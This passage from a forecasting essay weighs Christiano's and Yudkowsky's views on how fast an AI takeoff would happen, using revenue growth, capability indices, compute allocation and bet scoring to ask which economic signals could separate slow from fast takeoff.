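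He would define a slow takeoff by conditions in the period before the point of no return:

- Smaller AI failures give people something to learn from.
- The important AI systems differ from one another.
- Many people are worried about the risks.
- Several projects share the lead.
- New technologies have already made the world strange.

These conditions could hold even if takeoff fails the four-year test. Profitable weaker systems might have alarmed everyone for years while delays in adoption kept world output growing as usual. Takeoff could also pass the test without these conditions holding. Kokotajlo imagines a government that takes over a country's computing centers and builds an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. Soon no one can effectively oppose the AGI, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, so output still doubles over four years before it doubles in one.

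One objection is that world output is concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo accepts a vaguer definition because he thinks output is the wrong thing to measure, but the vagueness makes his version hard to use in a forecast or a bet, since people could disagree about whether a takeoff had been slow even after it was over.

Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a catastrophe, so growth should accelerate at least somewhat before AI causes one. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require AI to automate roughly 30% of human tasks, and that by then it could probably do enough to cause at least one kind of catastrophe. Christiano was not convinced, and argued in conversation with Kokotajlo that AI will greatly shorten product development, so companies will be able to deploy each system and speed up growth before a much better one arrives.

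Part of Kokotajlo's criticism does not apply to AI revenue, because revenue can become large long before world output changes. He accepts that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better measure than world output. By that measure, expectations fell in autumn 2026. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic's valuation dropped from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion before its listing. By late November, its shares were trading below their offer price, according to The Korea Times. But share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so they may not reflect the danger from an AI that its developer never sells.

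## Economic observations that could still separate the views

An observation can help settle the takeoff debate if people on different sides give it clearly different probabilities, if it arrives before takeoff, and if nothing else explains it equally well. A lot of AI news fails the first condition. For example, Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. Anyone who expects AI to become very valuable, whether gradually or suddenly, would expect developers to commit large sums to computing.

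Seven other observations are more promising, although none of them meets all three conditions well.

### The shape of coding revenue

Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to a testable disagreement about money when they discussed Codex in 2021. Christiano forecast annual doubling from under $10 million a year, which would give less than $320 million a year after five years. Yudkowsky allowed for much jumpier growth.

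The large developers don't publish their coding revenue separately, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that much of Anthropic's growth comes from businesses using Claude to write software and handle office work. Even if coding made up a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter sales, it would bring in $6.8 billion a year, or 21 times the forecast. On Christiano's schedule, coding models would have reached that level in about 2031. If nearly all of the sales came from coding, coding revenue would be almost eight years ahead of schedule.

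Christiano predicted the shape of the growth more accurately. The table shows Anthropic's revenue for each quarter since the start of 2025, calculated from figures in Hindustan Times, Ehsan and *Anthropic's IPO*.

| Quarter | Revenue | Multiple of the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.37 billion | |
| April–June 2025 | $0.79 billion | 2.1 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8 |
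| October–December 2025 | $2.05 billion | 1.5 |
| January–March 2026 | $4.74 billion | 2.3 |
| April–June 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.4 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.5 |

Revenue grew 1.9-fold per quarter on average. The largest quarterly increase, 2.4-fold, equaled about four months of average growth. Growth sped up at the start of 2026 but was back at its earlier pace two quarters later. None of these changes comes close to a discontinuity by AI Impacts' measure.

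A forecast Christiano made about machine translation, soon after the Codex discussion, provides a test that gives a different answer. He expected most of the growth in its value, measured on a logarithmic scale, to come in years when that value less than tripled. Anthropic fails this test by a wide margin because its sales grew more than ninefold in 2024 and nearly twelvefold in 2025. OpenAI's sales have grown about threefold a year, right at the limit. So whether AI revenue has grown "smoothly" depends on whether the word means without sudden breaks or without very fast years.

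Anthropic's shortage of computing power may also explain the absence of breaks. If a new model were suddenly far more useful, the company couldn't serve all the extra demand until more chips arrived. It could raise prices, but its sales might still grow more smoothly than its models' abilities.

Yudkowsky would have won one version of the bet. He said he might let Christiano take Christiano's own forecast for Codex, while Yudkowsky took "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted to bet on whether the value would be above or below some figure, because big jumps in value would surprise him but failures to earn money would not.

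To illustrate the scoring with invented numbers, suppose Christiano had given a 2% chance to coding revenue at least 20 times his forecast, and Yudkowsky had given it 10%. Revenue that high would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of 5. If Christiano had also given a 90% chance to growth without an obvious break, and Yudkowsky 60%, such growth would favor Christiano by a factor of 1.5. Together, the two observations would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of about 3.

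Neither man gave such numbers, so nobody can score the forecast properly. Scoring it with percentages I invented would also test the two men's forecasting more than their theories, because the gradualist argument doesn't require coding revenue to double each year rather than grow tenfold.

### Why the bets failed

In the same conversation, Yudkowsky suggested a bet that Christiano could win if Codex's income followed a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky could win if it looked jumpier, though he didn't know how to quantify the difference. Both saw ways the bet might be unfair to Yudkowsky. Christiano pointed out that programmers might adopt even a greatly improved Codex slowly, which would hide the jump. Yudkowsky worried that competition could keep earnings well below the product's value.

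Christiano later offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky choose. They discussed machine translation, which Christiano thought was worth about $100 million a year, and romantic chatbots, which Yudkowsky thought would reach $1 billion a year before self-driving cars could drive everywhere. But Yudkowsky felt they were still only outlining the future in broad terms.

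Yudkowsky thought the basic problem was that he and Christiano both predicted the near future by extrapolating current trends. In Yudkowsky's scenario, business continues as usual until the world suddenly starts to end, while in Christiano's, smooth growth continues and eventually ends the world without a sudden break. Yudkowsky also cared much less than Christiano about dollar amounts. Christiano replied that if their near-term predictions really were the same, Yudkowsky shouldn't later claim that events had proved him right.

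Even willing bettors would have needed a lot of bets. Christiano imagined eight surprising events, each of which he gave a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave 12%. If none of them happened, the odds would move toward Christiano by this factor:

**(0.96 / 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2**

If exactly one happened, they would move toward Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.6. Eight separate bets would therefore provide roughly one bit of evidence.

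Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one clear disagreement they could put numbers on. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance that AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave less than 4%. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores, which favors Yudkowsky by a factor of at least 4.

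The gold medal was not an economic observation, and Christiano had said it could come well before AI had a massive economic impact. He had also noted that theorem proving had attracted little investment, so there was room for rapid gains, which fits the gradualist explanation of AlphaGo. But he knew about the low investment when he made his forecast and still gave less than 4%, so it only partly excuses the forecast.

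When Yudkowsky and Christiano compared estimates, Yudkowsky listed fast progress on Olympiad problems as an early sign for his own view and a huge rise in world output as one for Christiano's. He called this a "pretty bare portfolio".

### Revenue of $1 trillion and $10 trillion

On the wider of Christiano's two ranges, the likelihood ratio in favor of slow takeoff would rise from 2.4 today to 3.5 if AI revenue reached $1 trillion a year, and to 7 if it reached $10 trillion. The rise to $1 trillion would shift the odds by a further factor of about 1.4, and the rise from there to $10 trillion by a factor of 2.

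AI revenue passing $1 trillion without a takeoff would matter more for people who expect a takeoff through automated research. If they expect it to begin when revenue is between $100 billion and $10 trillion, half of that range on a logarithmic scale would be ruled out, and the odds that they are right would fall by a factor of about 1.9 from today's level.

If OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue of $131 billion a year doubled each year, it would reach $1 trillion in about three years and $10 trillion in a little over six. At this year's combined growth rate of 5.9-fold, it would reach $1 trillion in just over one year and $10 trillion in about two and a half.

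Ordinary technologies could also account for the first trillion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative economic impact will be $22.5 trillion through 2031, which Anthropic cites in its prospectus as probably too low. If the estimate covers 2026 to 2031, the average is $3.75 trillion a year. Someone who doesn't expect AGI could still believe that AI companies will capture about a quarter of that, or nearly $1 trillion a year.

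Revenue of $10 trillion would be harder to reconcile with a later fast takeoff. It would equal 8.5% of last year's world output, which was $118 trillion according to a World Bank figure quoted in Mint. Yudkowsky's view could also accommodate $1 trillion from one lightly regulated part of the economy much more easily than the same amount from dozens of industries.

By then, though, people might disagree about whether AGI had already arrived. Davidson also starts measuring takeoff at roughly $10 trillion of output, and his median estimate of how long it would last was three years. Once revenue is this high, there might therefore be only a little time left to prepare.

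### Growth beyond $100 billion

In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, one commenter suggested watching whether AI companies can more than double their revenue each year even at levels like $100 billion. Most successful startups grow very rapidly for a short time and then slow down, because they don't keep dramatically improving their products. Continued doubling would suggest that AI development keeps producing new batches of successful products.

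The model's creators also consider revenue useful, but they give it less weight than their model. One of them pointed out that forecasts based on OpenAI's revenue differ from those based on Nvidia's, and that assuming a constant growth rate would be a mistake because startups' growth usually slows. Past startups are also a poor guide because none has grown to rival the world economy, so their record, taken literally, implies that AGI will never come.

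Another creator extrapolated the revenue trend anyway and found that AI would make up most of the world economy by the early 2030s. Starting from $131 billion, revenue would match world output in about six years if it tripled annually and about ten if it doubled.

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion in August and has since grown at an annualized rate of 2.4-fold to 3.8-fold. That is above the commenter's threshold, but a few months are too short a test. Inaccurate press reports can also distort the result. In September, Financial Express' *Anthropic’s annualised revenue tops $100 billion ahead of possible November IPO* relayed a New York Times report that Anthropic alone had passed $100 billion. Anthropic's prospectus later put its run rate at about $81 billion at the end of October, and Ehsan calculates that it was about $71 billion at the end of September.

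A full year of booked revenue would be a better test. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports that Anthropic is targeting revenue of $190–200 billion in 2028. If Anthropic's sales stay at October's rate for the rest of 2026, it will book about $53 billion this year. It would then need to grow about 1.9-fold a year to reach its 2028 target, so it could meet the target and still narrowly fail the test.

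Continued growth above twofold would mainly count against the view that AI will level off as an ordinary technology, including Byrnes's version of that view for LLMs, because gradualists and people who expect automated research both predict such growth. It wouldn't show that takeoff will be slow, because takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test if growth stayed above about threefold until AI made up a large share of the economy.

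### Revenue and measured capability

The gradualist argument assumes that slightly better AI is slightly more useful, so revenue should rise along with capability. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project found that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The same relation can be written as:

**revenue multiple = 10^(points gained / 15)**

A gain of 5 points then goes with about twice the revenue, and a gain of 10 points with 4.6 times.

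The 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 implies a twelvefold rise in revenue between their releases, which allows a rough check. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate rose 11-fold to 13-fold, from about $7 billion at the start of 2025 to between $76 billion and $94 billion in mid-2026. The match is close partly by luck, because two models from one company are a crude measure of the whole industry's progress. The relation doesn't hold for each company separately, since Anthropic's run rate grew roughly fiftyfold over that period and OpenAI's about fivefold.

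If revenue suddenly rose much more than the ECI implied, AI might have crossed a threshold that mattered to customers but barely showed up in tests. For example, an agent that finishes a job without help could be worth far more than one that almost finishes. Such a jump would support Yudkowsky's claim that a small technical change can have a huge effect.

A participant in the betting discussion gave GPT-3 as an example. Revenue from language models had been close to zero for years and began to rise shortly after GPT-3 appeared, even though the model stayed fairly close to the trend on a standard text-prediction test. People could have extended that trend correctly without knowing when customers would start paying. But revenue can also grow faster than the ECI for more ordinary reasons. Companies may be starting to use abilities that AI has had for a year, or a developer may have just received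 enough chips to serve its customers.

If the ECI rose much faster than revenue, that would fit the automated-research view. Developers might be keeping their best systems for themselves, or AI might be improving faster than customers could adopt it. But the gap could also come from price cuts or from developers training models to do well on tests. Data on prices and on how much work customers give AI would help distinguish these explanations.

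A fast takeoff could also happen even if the relation held perfectly. Revenue would rise from $131 billion a year to $1 trillion after a gain of 13 points, and to $10 trillion after a gain of 28. If AGI were only 15 points above today's best models, AI would be earning about $1.3 trillion a year when it arrived, far below the tens of trillions that Christiano expects in a slow takeoff. A steady relation is evidence against a jump, but it is only weak evidence about takeoff speed unless someone knows where AGI lies on the scale.

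### A cheap system worth a fortune

Christiano said it would be "crazy" for someone to spend $1 billion and then generate $100 billion a year in revenue. He wouldn't be at all surprised by a project worth ten times its research cost if people had picked it out because it worked well.

Anthropic's operating costs, calculated by adding its operating losses to its revenue, came to about $50 billion from the start of 2024 through September 2026. Its October revenue run rate of $81 billion is 1.6 times that sum. Counting only the roughly $16 billion it spent in 2024 and 2025 raises the ratio to about 5. Anthropic is a very successful business by either measure, but both ratios are far below the hundredfold return that Christiano would find crazy.

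A real case of a team building a product that earns far more than it cost would be strong evidence for discontinuists, because gradualists expect heavy investment to use up such opportunities. But the costs would have to include other teams' failed attempts and any earlier work the team relied on. If a hundred teams each spent $1 billion and only one built a product earning $100 billion a year, the field would have spent $1 for each dollar of annual revenue. A small team that adapted a freely available model would also be relying on training someone else had paid for. The clearest case would be a team that succeeded with its own method when few others had tried anything similar.

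The absence of such a case would be weaker evidence for gradualists. Yudkowsky thinks regulation could stop an extremely capable prototype from earning much, and Byrnes expects a team with brain-like AI not to release anything until it has superintelligence. The first cheap system of this kind could also start the takeoff, in which case the evidence would come too late.

### Computing power kept for research

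Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least 52% of its computing budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025, and at least 66% a year later. Someone who expects automated research would predict this rise, because computing power becomes more valuable for research as AI gets better at it.

Gradualists can explain the same increase. They expect developers to reinvest in better products, and Anthropic has also become much more efficient: its revenue rose 14-fold between the two periods, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. A company that needs fewer chips per dollar of sales can give more of them to researchers even if it doesn't believe an intelligence explosion is near.

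Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing fell in the third quarter, possibly because it moved more computing to research. But the company had also warned that new hardware would arrive before the revenue to match it, which could explain the fall. Revenue per employee is also weak evidence of automation, because it can rise simply when customers buy more. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in a year.

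A more telling sign would be a developer cutting the total computing power it uses to serve customers while its overall supply was growing. It would be giving up a lot of sales, presumably because it expected to gain even more from research. Anthropic hasn't done this, since its spending on serving customers more than doubled.

Such a cut would help separate the automated-research view from the other two, but it wouldn't show that the research was succeeding. Outsiders might also learn of it too late. Anthropic published its figures for the first half of the year only in October, and Tom's Hardware still had to estimate how much went to research. If AI were doubling its efficiency every few weeks, most of the takeoff could happen during a delay of several months.

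### A year of 10% growth

Christiano proposed a bet on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year before any catastrophe. He thought this very likely but worried that it might come too late to help. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would sound like Christiano's forecast coming true if AI was clearly the cause.

There is no sign yet that AI is speeding up world economic growth. If OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue tripled next year and every extra dollar added a dollar to world output, growth would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

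The two-part economy from the previous section shows how late the sign might come. Suppose the world economy would grow by about 3.5% a year without AI. AI would then have to add nearly $8 trillion in one year to bring growth to 10%. If AI output triples every year, it must begin that year at about $4 trillion. The first one-year doubling of world output then begins roughly two years after the year of 10% growth ends.

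At sixfold growth, AI output needs to start at only about $1.6 trillion, and the gap shrinks to about eight months. At eightfold growth, the gap is about five months, and waiting for official statistics could take up much of that time. People would therefore get the least warning in the fastest takeoffs, when they would need it most.

A recovery from a recession or pandemic could produce a similar growth rate, so economists would also have to trace the extra output to AI. That should be possible if AI were adding trillions of dollars a year.

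### What each observation can separate

The table uses "gradualists or discontinuists" for evidence about whether capability will jump. "Slow or fast" refers only to Christiano's test.

| Observation | Late 2026 | What it helps to separate | Other explanations | Does it come in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding revenue grows without a break | Growth is far above Christiano's forecast, with no obvious break | Gradualists or discontinuists, weakly | A shortage of chips makes sales look smooth | Yes |
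| Revenue passes $1 trillion, then $10 trillion, before AGI | $131 billion a year | Slow or fast | An ordinary technology could earn the first trillion | Probably at $1 trillion, perhaps barely at $10 trillion |
| Revenue more than doubles yearly beyond $100 billion | 2.4-fold to 3.8-fold since August, annualized | Takeoff or no takeoff; slow or fast if growth stays above threefold | Companies are still adopting older abilities | Yes, but it needs at least a year of data |
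| Revenue breaks away from the ECI | No clear break for the two companies combined | Gradualists or discontinuists if revenue leaps; automated research if it lags | Prices, delayed adoption, training for tests | Perhaps |
| A cheap project earns about 100 times its cost | Anthropic's ratio is between about 1.6 and 5 | Gradualists or discontinuists, mainly if it happens | Luck, or work that others paid for | It could be the takeoff itself |
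| Developers cut computing for customers to do more research | Research's share is up, but so is spending on customers | Automated research or the other views | Investment in future products | Possibly too late, because disclosure is slow |
| World output grows 10% in a year because of AI | No sign | Gradualists or discontinuists | Recovery from a slump | Possibly only months before the first one-year doubling |
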